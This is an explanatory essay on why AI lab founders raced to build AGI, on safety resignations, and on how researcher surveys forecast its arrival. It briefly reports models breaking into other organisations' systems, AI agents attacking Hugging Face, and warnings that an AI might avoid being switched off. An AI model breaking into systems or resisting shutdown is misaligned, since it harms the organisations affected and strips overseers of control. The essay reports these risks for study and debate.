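Some people set out to build AGI themselves out of fear. They reasoned that somebody would build it regardless, so it had better be somebody careful. The founders of three of the leading AI companies made some version of this argument, and each new company gave the next one's founders another reason to worry.

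Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. In 2011, Legg told an interviewer that he considered AI the number one risk of the century, slightly ahead of an engineered disease. When Google bought the company in 2014, the founders asked it to set up an ethics board. DeepMind fits the argument least well of the three because it had no serious rival in 2010. Its founders feared the technology and also wanted to build it, but winning a race was not yet their main reason.

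OpenAI's founders were thinking about a race from the start. On 25 May 2015, Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not" (Internal Tech Emails, *Elon Musk and OpenAI*). If so, he thought, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and pay the researchers like start-up employees.

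Over the next six months, Altman and Musk worked out the details. The Decoder's *A 2015 email from Sam Altman to Elon Musk* describes a plan for a small, elite team that would create the first AGI for everyone's benefit, with a leadership group of five that included both men. Altman also had a letter about AI regulation ready to release. He suggested holding it until the lab was under way, when he could say that doing the work had made him think about what constraints the world needed. Musk replied "Agree on all", according to Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*. In a November email that OpenAI later published, Altman proposed that the bylaws require the board's consent before the lab released any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. OpenAI announced itself in December.

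Musk was at least as worried about who would control AGI as about the technology itself. In a 2016 email that Tom's Hardware quotes, he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and he feared that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". OpenAI's leaders say he later tried to make OpenAI part of his car company, Tesla. Fortune (2024) quotes him arguing that only Tesla had any hope of becoming a "counterweight to Google", and that even its chance was small.

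These emails are unusually good evidence because their writers did not expect the public to read them. But Altman was trying to win over a wealthy backer, so he had reason to choose arguments that Musk would like. The emails also became public because Musk sued OpenAI. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* combines court documents with others that OpenAI published on its blog, and both sides had an interest in which ones people saw.

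OpenAI made the private argument a public principle in 2018, when its Charter said that the company had to be at the cutting edge to have any influence. Three years later, a group of OpenAI employees led by Dario and Daniela Amodei applied similar reasoning to OpenAI itself and left to found Anthropic. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing how it wants its model Claude to behave. In it, the company called its strategy a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. Anthropic wrote this nearly five years after its founding, and publishing it also gave the company a public defence. But Coxon, a researcher who resigned in protest in 2026, described the company's thinking in much the same way, writing that Anthropic's staff "believe no one else will act responsibly,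 so they must do it themselves".

Musk made the argument again in July 2023, when he launched xAI. Hagy (2023) observed that Musk and Altman agreed AI could wipe out humanity, and that this was why they were racing each other to build a safe superintelligence. Four months before the launch, Musk had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful systems.

### Does another careful builder help?

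Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Somebody will build AGI whether or not we do.
2. How well it goes depends a lot on who builds it first.
3. We would be more careful than whoever would otherwise be first.
4. We can reach the front, and stay there, without becoming less careful.
5. By joining, we would not increase the danger by more than our care reduces it.

People usually leave out the fifth premise, which is the one critics attack. A new competitor gives everyone else a reason to hurry, which leaves less time for safety work. A new competitor can also make the first premise come true. In 2015, Altman could point to only one company that was clearly ahead. By the time xAI launched, there were several, and three of them existed partly because their founders did not trust the others.

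The fourth and fifth premises can fail even if the first three are true. Suppose one company is working on AGI and has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it gets there first. Careful companies, each with a 10% chance, then join one at a time. Every company is equally likely to win, and only the winner's risk counts. In the last column, each new entrant also adds two percentage points to every company's risk by speeding up the race.

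| Companies in the race | Risk if entry has no effect on the race | Risk if each entrant adds 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| The original company | 20% | 20% |
| One careful entrant | 15% | 17% |
| Two careful entrants | 13.3% | 17.3% |
| Three careful entrants | 12.5% | 18.5% |

The first careful entrant reduces the risk in both columns. In the last column, the second and third increase it, because the race already includes a careful company and adding another helps less. These numbers are invented, and the result depends on how founders judge their rivals. If the second company were as reckless as the first, a careful third company would again reduce the risk. Founders of new AI companies, who are not neutral judges, generally do think the existing companies are reckless.

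There is some evidence that new entrants speed up AI development. Altman had proposed OpenAI so that someone other than Google would build general intelligence first. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red" and hurried to release their own products.

One reply from defenders of the labs is that the race would have happened anyway, because AI is worth so much money that Google, its competitors and China would have pursued it even without the worried founders. It is plausible that they would have done so eventually, but less convincing that they would have moved as quickly, and we can't know how the 2010s would have gone without OpenAI.

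Another reply is that a lab has to work on advanced AI to learn how to make it safe. In *What could make AI conscious?*, an interviewer raised the objection with Zaremba, saying that OpenAI's results seemed to be less about safety than about showing the power of AI. Zaremba answered that one of its safety efforts had been to work out in advance what it would take to build AGI, including the resources needed. Such a forecast helps people prepare, but it also helps anyone who wants to build AGI. He gave Fridman a stronger argument, which was that if a lab releases a series of slightly better systems, outsiders can find the faults in each one, whereas holding back a powerful system and then releasing it all at once could have a chaotic effect on the world.

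OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further in September 2026, arguing that making future AI safe will require more powerful AI (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). If he is right, stopping too early would also harm safety. But Pachocki also called a race towards self-improving AI risky, and favoured voluntary slowdowns and binding rules for every company. His argument therefore supports building more capable AI at some point, but it doesn't support the present speed.

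The objection about racing also applies less to someone who joins an existing lab than to someone who founds a new one. Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote an influential report on the risk of power-seeking AI, left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its model Claude. If he had stayed away, Anthropic would still have built Claude, perhaps with a worse character. It is harder to say whether a safety researcher's presence also draws talented people to a lab and so speeds up its work.

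The evidence is mixed for the fourth premise, that a lab can stay careful while competing. Nolan reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both took steps to pause training after their models broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, which a company that cared only about winning might not have done. Yet OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a much more powerful model on 28 August. Anthropic said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building because they face commercial pressure and fear "less responsible" competitors.

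### Researchers who left or declined

Eliezer Yudkowsky is probably the best-known person to go from wanting to build AGI to opposing it. In 2000, he co-founded the Singularity Institute to create a superintelligence as soon as possible. Within a few years he concluded that such a machine would probably be lethal unless researchers first worked out how to give it the right goals, and the institute turned to that problem instead. His warnings helped persuade some people that AGI was important enough to build.

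Many researchers who left a lab over safety went on to build AI elsewhere. Anthropic's founders did so in 2021. Jan Leike resigned as a head of safety research at OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had taken second place to "shiny products", and joined Anthropic the same month. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, also left that May and started a company called Safe Superintelligence. These people had lost confidence in OpenAI but still acted on the argument that careful people should build AGI.

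Others stopped building altogether. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly as AGI approached, and he later published forecasts and warnings. Hinton had left Google the year before to speak freely about the dangers. It is less clear whether Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 for similar reasons. NE Herald's *Mrinank Sharma* quotes him as saying he had achieved what he wanted there.

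Jacob Coxon attacked the argument most directly when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He granted that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes, but called joining the race "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack". He wrote that people would need extraordinary confidence that no better path was available to justify rushing the work of making AI safe. He thought there was a better path, and believed it had become easier for American labs to agree on a slower pace after AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face that July. A global agreement might need more, such as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

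Coxon therefore rejected the first premise, that somebody will build AGI regardless, and questioned whether any company had the right to act on the other four. Feinberg's proposal for a worldwide vote had rested on a similar view of who should decide.

He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had resigned two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have become his, so leaving cost him money, though he still held shares in OpenAI. He had been at Anthropic for only four months and said he had not seen it compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he worried that it would have to cut corners later. He also thought that fear of OpenAI and China sometimes amounted to "excessive paranoia", which helped people justify pressing on. He did not think current models could cause extinction. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he feared a system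 that improves itself faster than people can supervise it.

Several of the people Coxon criticised agreed with much of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", but published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building. In *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) concluded that the two sides had never disagreed about the facts, which is nearly right about the danger. But they did disagree about whether enough people could agree to slow down, and that is also a question of fact, though the answer depends partly on what the labs choose to do.

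This is why a single resignation is little evidence for or against the first premise. If one researcher leaves, the lab hires another and the work goes on, so each person who stays can truthfully say that it would have happened without them. That would not be true if most of them stopped together. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI labs signed a letter asking for ways to deliberately slow automated AI development, a change none of them could bring about by resigning individually.

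## How did AI researchers regard the goal before 2020?

AI researchers set out to build general intelligence from the start. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and three colleagues (1955) proposed that ten people work on it for two months in the summer of 1956. They conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it, and they wanted machines that used language, formed concepts and improved themselves. They expected the summer to produce only a significant advance on one or more of these problems. In an Open Philanthropy review of the original sources, Muehlhauser (2016) found that some of the first AI researchers thought human-level machines might take only a couple of decades. Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky made predictions that later embarrassed the field.

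By the early 1970s, most AI researchers had realised how hard the problem was. According to American Heritage, they reached dead ends, such as programs that understood a simple children's story far worse than a four-year-old, and narrowed their work to vision or robots. After a critical report by James Lighthill in 1973, the British government stopped supporting AI research at all but two universities, and the American military cut its funding at about the same time. Funding returned in the 1980s, but mostly for "expert systems", programs that followed a specialist's rules for a narrow job. Trying to build general intelligence had become disreputable. The AI researcher Drew McDermott wrote in 1976 that his field had always been "on the border of respectability, and therefore on the border of crackpottery". Nils Nilsson, one of the field's early leaders, later complained that colleagues concerned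 about respectability were turning from human-level machines to tools that merely help people think.

### Legg's forecast of 2028

Many researchers still hoped to build human-level intelligence, even if they rarely wrote about it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2018) thought this goal had attracted most of the people who entered the field in its first sixty years, though he added that nobody was close to achieving it. A small group pursued it openly. Ben Goertzel, whom Lex Fridman introduced on his podcast as a central figure in this group, helped to organise its annual conference, which began in 2008.

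Shane Legg left the best record of what someone in this group believed. In December 2009, he was studying neuroscience in London and was about to co-found DeepMind. Legg (2009), in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, gave 2025 as the likeliest single year for roughly human-level AGI and 2028 as his average, and was 90% confident that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036. He argued from two trends:

1. The fastest supercomputers had improved exponentially for decades, and he expected them to reach 10^18 calculations a second by 2020. Hardware would then no longer be the obstacle.
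2. Neuroscientists were finding mechanisms in the brain that resembled known AI methods, such as reinforcement learning. They understood the cortex much less well, but he guessed that within ten years neural networks and similar methods would be good enough to do its job.

He was nearly right about hardware. The fastest machine of 2020 reached a little under half of his figure, and another passed it in 2022. He was also looking at the right kind of algorithm three years before most of the field.

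In the comments, Carl Shulman challenged Legg's confidence, asking how he could be 90% sure of such a narrow window when equally well-informed people, such as the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, disagreed. Legg replied, "Let's hope that he's right." He said that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and AGI gave dates similar to his, but admitted that they were probably a biased sample.

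In 2011, Legg told the blogger Alexander Kruel that there was a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, a 50% chance by 2028 and a 90% chance by 2050. His 2009 forecast had also given 2028, but as an average rather than a 50% date, and its range had allowed for much shorter delays. According to Frontier Voices, he was still giving a date of about 2028 in December 2025, for what he now calls "minimal AGI".

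Legg's date was early even compared with those of other people interested enough to answer such questions. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* gives 2035 as the median year by which the experts Kruel interviewed saw a 50% chance, and a Future of Humanity Institute survey from the same period found 2050.

At the end of 2011, Legg predicted an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, meaning one system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language, and could solve simple problems it had never seen. By the end of 2019, researchers had built systems with each of these skills, but nobody had convincingly combined them. DeepMind's Gato, which came closest, appeared in 2022 and could not process sound.

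Legg told TIME that he used to bring up AGI with people to see how they reacted, because many found the idea "completely bonkers". In 2009 he wrote that most AGI researchers he knew left the term out of their papers for fear that colleagues would call them cranks. If he was right, papers from those years understate how many researchers were interested in AGI, although we can't tell by how much.

### The image-recognition result of 2012

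In the summer of 2012, American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* described AI as popular again, but for practical reasons. Translation programs counted which words tended to appear together in bilingual texts, with no knowledge of grammar, and the best checkers program relied on search and a huge library of positions. Minsky had recently complained at a mathematics meeting that people were neglecting the field's deepest goals. The article mentions neural networks only as one side of an old dispute about how to study thought.

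That autumn, Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students entered a neural network in ImageNet, a contest in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Their program, AlexNet, left the right category out of its top five guesses about 15% of the time, compared with about 26% for the runner-up. In earlier systems, people had mostly decided which features of a picture the program should look for. AlexNet learned its own features in layers, starting with edges and building up to whole objects.

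David Krueger, who now heads Evitable, was deciding what to study at graduate school when he took Hinton's online course that year. As a student in 2009, he had heard a short lecture on neural networks that ended with the conventional view that they didn't work. Now he learned about AlexNet and saw a network write rambling text one character at a time, making up plausible new words. He had thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away. He says that in one afternoon he changed his estimate to a couple of decades.

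Few other people seem to have drawn such a strong conclusion from the result. Hinton, who had helped build AlexNet, still thought in 2015 that such AI was many decades away. When Krueger joined the University of Montreal's deep learning group in 2013, he wanted to know whether the experts had good reasons not to worry about extinction, were looking forward to AI replacing humanity, or hadn't thought about it. He found that a few were looking forward to being replaced, but most hadn't thought about it.

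Google hired Hinton and his two students in 2013, and Facebook hired Yann LeCun the same year, but neither company needed to believe in AGI to see the value of a program that could recognise photographs. Google's purchase of DeepMind in January 2014, for a reported several hundred million dollars, is better evidence that AGI was becoming a respectable goal again, because DeepMind had said openly that it wanted to build general intelligence and had almost nothing to sell.

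DeepMind's main result at the time was a program that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. Legg had told Kruel that AGI would be getting close when a machine could learn a very wide range of games this way and transfer its understanding from one to another. By 2015, the program had learned 49 games, which met the first condition, but it had to learn each one from scratch, without using what it had learned from the others.

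### "Superintelligence" and the open letter

Before Bostrom's book, Krueger's colleagues rarely discussed the subject. When one of them asked over drinks what would happen after superhuman AI arrived, Krueger said he thought it would "eat the earth", and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy.

In *Superintelligence*, published in July 2014, Bostrom argued that a machine far more capable than people might pursue goals its makers never intended and might be impossible for them to stop. Newspapers ran simplified versions of this argument, and Krueger recalls that almost every AI researcher was annoyed. But he thinks the annoyance helped, because researchers who would have ignored the subject felt they had to defend themselves in public.

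The nonprofit Future of Life Institute gave AI researchers a more respectable way to discuss general intelligence. In January 2015, the institute brought them together with economists, lawyers and others in Puerto Rico, then published an open letter calling for research on making AI "robust and beneficial". Elon Musk gave $10 million for the research. Thousands of people eventually signed the letter, including Hassabis, Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, another leader of deep learning, who was supervising Krueger's master's degree.

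Researchers could sign the letter without expecting AGI soon or fearing it, because it was cautious enough for a sceptic. Bengio, who signed, went on Radio Canada to play down the alarm in the press, and Krueger remembers him blaming it on people reading too much science fiction. The research agenda attached to the letter went further, warning that a system choosing the best way to complete a task might, as a natural step towards its goal, avoid being switched off.

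When Bengio shared the radio interview with his research group, along with an article criticising the letter, Krueger replied that he agreed more with the alarmists. The discussion ran to 66 replies, 21 of them from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. In person, Bengio argued that whales have bigger brains than people but aren't superintelligent. This is a fair objection to the idea that size alone produces intelligence, but it has little bearing on a machine that people deliberately design to be intelligent.

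Krueger published his account more than a decade later, after making AI risk his career. He remembers nearly everyone he spoke to mocking him and calling him crazy. An email of his from the time, which he reproduces, is more hopeful. In it he complained that the research agenda lacked urgency, probably on purpose to gain wider support, but also wrote that the study of risks from very advanced AI was "rapidly evolving into a reputable scientific field". His memory and the email are probably both accurate, since a subject can gain respectable supporters while most people in a laboratory still laugh at it.

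### Ng's remark about Mars

In March 2015, two months after the letter, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese technology company Baidu, dismissed the concern in a widely quoted remark. He said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. In his view, people might face the problem one day, but nobody could do anything useful about it yet.

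Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook and was one of the first prominent researchers to share Bostrom's concern, later objected to comparing it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He argued that nobody was trying to overpopulate Mars, whereas companies were spending billions to build general intelligence. He thought a better comparison was a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

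Russell's reply addresses whether AGI might arrive, but not whether early safety work would help. Some researchers who worried about AGI also doubted that it would. Legg told Kruel in 2011 that it was hard to make something safe when nobody knew how it would work. He thought some theoretical questions were worth studying, but that abstract analysis would be "very shaky" without a better understanding of AGI. One reader answered that people can study a range of possible designs, and check which are safe, before building any of them. The real disagreement with Ng was over whether such early work would help, and in 2015 neither side had much evidence.

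Ng took AGI seriously, despite his Mars remark. In 2010 he had proposed to Google's leaders that they train neural networks on vast amounts of data with a lot of computing power, and suggested that this could lead to AGI. Google accepted, and he founded its Google Brain team. "I was actually quite bullish about AGI, even back then," he told TIME, which notes that such talk could get a person labelled a kook at the time.

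Ng said this in 2023 about his views in 2010, so it isn't direct evidence of what he believed when he made the Mars remark. His two statements are also compatible, because one is about whether people can build AGI and the other about whether its dangers deserved attention yet. But his case shows why public dismissals from the 2010s are a poor guide to private belief, since someone who mocked the fear of AGI could still hope to build it. Hinton, by contrast, feared how governments would use AI but kept working on it.

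### AlphaGo and the experts who expected more time

Most experts thought people would keep beating programs at the board game Go for years, because it has far too many possible positions for a program to search them all. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom estimated that programs might beat the human champion in about a decade if they kept improving at the same rate.

Less than two years later, in March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. It used one neural network to pick out promising moves and another to estimate who was winning, so it had to search only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. It had learned first from records of human games and then by playing against itself.

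Some people took the victory as a sign that true AI needed no more big breakthroughs. LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, called this claim completely wrong in a Facebook post that month. He pointed out that people and animals learn mostly by observing the world, without anybody labelling what they see or rewarding each correct action, and that nobody knew how to make machines do this well. Unlike most jobs, Go also has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can practise it millions of times at no risk.

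AlphaGo doesn't seem to have changed the general view of AGI. In October 2016, a White House report on AI described a consensus among private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. LeCun's objection was a good reason not to think the match had brought researchers most of the way to AGI. But experts had been wrong by about eight years about Go, a well-defined problem, so they arguably should have been less sure that AGI, which nobody could define, was at least decades away.

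DeepMind soon made the system more general. AlphaGo Zero (2017) was given only the rules and no human games, and it beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none. Two months later, DeepMind applied nearly the same method to chess and the Japanese game shogi. These results weakened the objection that such programs depended on human examples, although all three games had fixed rules and a clear winner.

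### The Asilomar principles

The Future of Life Institute held a second meeting in January 2017 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on guidelines for genetic engineering in 1975. The participants drafted principles for AI and kept the 23 that at least 90% of them supported.

According to one principle, advanced AI "could represent a profound change in the history of life on Earth", and people should plan for it with matching care and resources. This is close to the claim that AGI would be the most consequential technology. Another principle is that people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI's abilities, since there is no consensus. Hassabis and Bengio both signed the principles, though Bengio had played down such claims on the radio two years earlier.

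The principles required less agreement than they appear to. Someone who gave AGI a 5% chance this century could accept that it "could" be profound, and to accept the principle about upper limits, people only had to admit that they didn't know. The organisers also chose whom to invite, and a few hundred people at most attended, compared with about 8,000 at the field's largest conference that year, so the meeting doesn't show what most of the field thought. It does show that eminent researchers could now endorse the importance of advanced AI without damaging their reputations, which would have been much harder in 2009.

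Nicholas Carlini's experience suggests that many researchers had missed the discussion entirely. He studies how to attack machine learning systems and was working at Google in 2019. Carlini (2025) recalls in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* that this was the first year he came across a serious argument that advanced models might lead to bad outcomes, almost five years after *Superintelligence* was published. Krueger had been arguing about such risks since 2014, but he worked in one of the few groups at the centre of deep learning and started many of the arguments himself.

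### Could scale alone be enough?

When Ng wrote his proposal to Google in 2010, he had little evidence that more data and computing power would lead towards AGI. Researchers had more evidence by 2018. That May, OpenAI calculated that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012, a total increase of about 300,000 times. In a talk that November, Ilya Sutskever, one of the two students behind AlexNet and by then OpenAI's chief scientist, said that AGI in the near term was highly uncertain but that people should take the possibility seriously.

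OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019. It had trained the model to predict the next word in text from about eight million web pages. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns), more than ten times as many as its predecessor. It could also answer some questions, summarise articles and translate a little without being trained specifically for those tasks, though it usually did them badly. A month later, Richard Sutton argued in his essay "The Bitter Lesson" that, over the history of AI, general methods that could use more computing power had done better than other methods.

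Together, these results suggested an argument that scale might be enough:

1. In chess, Go, speech and vision, methods that made good use of more computing had eventually beaten methods with more human knowledge built in.
2. To predict text well, a program needs to know something about nearly everything people write about.
3. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 in four sizes. Each larger one predicted text better, and even the largest had not yet learned all it could from its training text.
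4. Companies could afford to build much larger networks.

This kind of training also provided some of what LeCun had said in 2016 was missing, because the network learned from raw text without labels. LeCun has never accepted that predicting text is enough.

Others doubted that scale would be enough. The psychologist Gary Marcus argued in January 2018 that deep learning needed far too much data and coped badly with situations unlike its training, so researchers would have to combine it with other methods to reach general intelligence. Brooks answered Sutton within days. He pointed out that successful image-recognition networks relied on human ingenuity, because their designers had built them to recognise an object wherever it appeared in the picture. He also thought that progress should not depend on ever-larger computing bills.

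Sutton's history was good evidence that computing power would keep improving performance on particular tasks, but weaker evidence about general intelligence, which no method had yet reached. The third step was the most important and the least certain in 2019, because it relied on a trend across only four models. Someone could reasonably have thought scaling was worth a large bet without expecting it to succeed. Microsoft made such a bet that July, when it invested $1 billion in OpenAI and named AGI as the purpose of the partnership.

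OpenAI initially withheld the largest version of GPT-2 for fear that people would misuse it, and hosted a dinner in San Francisco to discuss the implications. Carlini went as Google's representative to argue against this caution, which he thought was unreasonable. He still thinks GPT-2 was harmless, but now says he was right "for the wrong reasons". It was harmless because it was incompetent, and the people he was arguing with had been worried about what later models might do.

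## What have surveys of AI researchers found about its timing and importance?

Surveys are better evidence of what a typical AI researcher believed than stories about individuals like Krueger, Legg or Ng. Researchers' combined estimate of when there would be a 50% chance of human-level machines barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 18 years earlier in two and a half years. But rewording the question can shift the estimate by much more than 18 years.

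### Forecasts from 1972 to 2024

The British AI pioneer Donald Michie ran the earliest well-known survey in 1972. He asked 67 computer scientists how long it would take to build a computer with the intelligence of an adult, and gave them five choices, from 5 years to more than 50. The median response was 50 years.

Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people at the 2009 AGI conference. Respondents gave 2040 as the year by which a machine would have a 50% chance of passing the Turing test, which requires it to converse in writing without people being able to tell it from a human. People who attend an AGI conference probably take AGI more seriously than most of their colleagues do.

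Müller and Bostrom (2025), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, reported a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which they tried to reach beyond enthusiasts. They questioned people at several conferences, members of the Greek AI society and the 100 most-cited authors in AI. The median estimate was 2040 for the whole group and 2050 for the 29 highly cited authors who replied.

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of surveys of AI researchers. It sends the surveys to everyone it can reach who has recently published at leading AI conferences. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the newest results, which the project collected in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran a separate survey in 2019.

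| Fielded | People invited | Replies | Response rate | Milestone | 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 (Michie) | British and American computer scientists | 67 | Unknown | Adult human-level intelligence | 2022 |
| 2009 (AGI-09) | Conference participants | 21 | Unknown | Passing the Turing test | 2040 |
| 2012–13 | Four groups, including highly cited authors | 170 | 31% | Doing most professions as well as a typical person | 2040 |
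| 2016 | Authors at two conferences | 352 | 21% | HLMI | 2061 |
| 2019 (Zhang) | Authors at the same two conferences | 296 on this question | 17% for the whole survey | Doing over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker | 2060 |
| 2022 | Authors at the same two conferences | 738 | 17% | HLMI | 2060 |
| 2023 | Authors at five conferences and in one journal | 2,778 | 15% | HLMI | 2047 |
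| December 2024 | Authors at the same five conferences and in the journal | 1,580 analysed | 10% | HLMI | 2042 |

The figures for 2024 come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, then removed people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio gives the 2022 survey's forecast as 2059, as AI Impacts originally did, but AI Impacts' later paper gives 2060.

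The first three rows are weak evidence of whether opinion changed, because each survey asked a different group about a different milestone. The four surveys about HLMI are much easier to compare because AI Impacts kept the questions almost identical. Their combined forecast for HLMI fell from 45 years away in 2016 to 18 years away by the end of 2024.

The most recent estimate from a large survey with a systematic sample is 2042, but this is not what AI researchers believe now. Respondents answered in December 2024, before most of the advances and incidents of 2025 and 2026.

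### How individual answers become one date

The combined date isn't the answer of any particular researcher. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) uses the following method:

1. Each respondent gives three points. Some name the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the milestone. Others give its probability by three fixed dates.
2. The analysts fit a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to those points. This gives an estimate of the person's probability for every year.
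3. They average all the curves, year by year.
4. The 50% year is the point where the average curve crosses 50%.

Here is an example with three invented researchers:

| Probability of HLMI by | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 | 2075 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early forecaster | 50% | 80% | 95% | 100% |
| Middle forecaster | 20% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| Sceptic | 1% | 3% | 6% | 15% |
| Average | 24% | 44% | 59% | 70% |

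The average reaches 50% in about 2049, four years after the middle forecaster's date, because the sceptic's low probabilities reduce it. The average also rises more slowly than either of the first two forecasts. By 2075 it is only 70%, even though two of the three researchers are almost certain that HLMI will have arrived. A wide combined forecast can therefore mean that individuals are unsure, that they disagree, or both.

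A single year therefore leaves out much of the forecast. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported that the 2023 respondents collectively gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Someone deciding how urgently to prepare might care more about the 10% date.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends reporting at least two points on the probability distribution. It suggests saying that experts see a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103. These dates are much later than the forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) alone, because they combine it with answers to a question about occupations.

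### Every task, or every job?

AI Impacts asks some respondents about HLMI, which is about every *task*, and others about full automation of labour, which is about every *occupation*. It tells both groups to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to think about what is feasible rather than what people will adopt.

Surveys have consistently found that AI researchers expect full automation of occupations to come much later than machines that can do every task. This is inconsistent, because occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. The two dates should therefore be close, or full automation should come first.

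| Survey | 50% year for HLMI | 50% year for full automation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Even the smallest gap is about three times as large as the total change in the HLMI date since 2016. AI Impacts assigns the questions at random, so the more sceptical respondents are very unlikely to have received the question about occupations each time. *AI Impacts Survey*, by thezvi, discusses whether framing explains the gap.

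The order of the questions may explain some of the gap. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name an occupation they expect to be among the last automated. This brings hard cases to mind, whereas someone who reads only the words "every task" may picture tasks that computers already do well. People may also think of a job as more than its tasks, or forget the instruction to ignore adoption. Portfolio reports that the survey's organisers still don't know why the gap is so large.

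If hard cases explain the gap, the later dates might reflect more careful thought, which would make 2042 less reliable. But the gap is much smaller for the 10% dates. In 2023, these were 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for full automation, only ten years apart. The claim that general intelligence might arrive soon enough to matter now is therefore less sensitive to this wording than the 50% dates suggest.

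### Asking for a year or for a probability

In the 2016 survey, forecasts differed depending on whether respondents were asked for a year or a probability. The median respondent asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving said within 40 years. The median respondent asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years said 30%, when an answer consistent with the first group's would have been 50%.

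The same thing happened with most narrower tasks and jobs. People asked how likely an event is by a fixed date generally give later forecasts than people asked when it will reach a fixed probability. Perhaps asking when the chance will reach 50% encourages people to assume that the event will happen and to think only about when.

The effect can be very large when combined with the wording about occupations. In 2016, Grace's team asked some respondents how likely machines were to be able to do everything within 20 years. The median answer was 10% when the question was about tasks, but 0.01% when it was about occupations. Other respondents gave the number of years until the chance reached 50%, and their median answer was 40 years for tasks and 90 for occupations.

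AI Impacts divides respondents between the two formats and combines their answers, so neither format alone determines the result. But nobody knows whether researchers' actual beliefs lie between the two formats' results. Comparing HLMI dates across surveys is safer, because AI Impacts has used the same mix of formats each time.

### Did individual researchers change their minds?

The combined date can change even if no researcher changes their forecast. Suppose 100 researchers answer a survey, and 60 expect HLMI in 2070 while 40 expect it in 2040. The median is 2070. A few years later, all 100 repeat their answers, and 40 new respondents say 2040. Now 80 of the 140 respondents say 2040, so the median is 30 years earlier. AI Impacts averages curves, which makes such jumps less abrupt, but new respondents can still shift the average.

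This worry is realistic because forecasts differ widely between groups of researchers. In 2016, respondents who had done their undergraduate degrees in Asia expected HLMI in about 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had studied in North America. If the share of authors from Asia grew, the combined forecast would become earlier even if neither group changed its views.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether individuals had changed their minds by surveying some of the same people who had answered in 2016. Forty-nine of them gave a new forecast for the main question in 2019, and the researchers found no significant shift.

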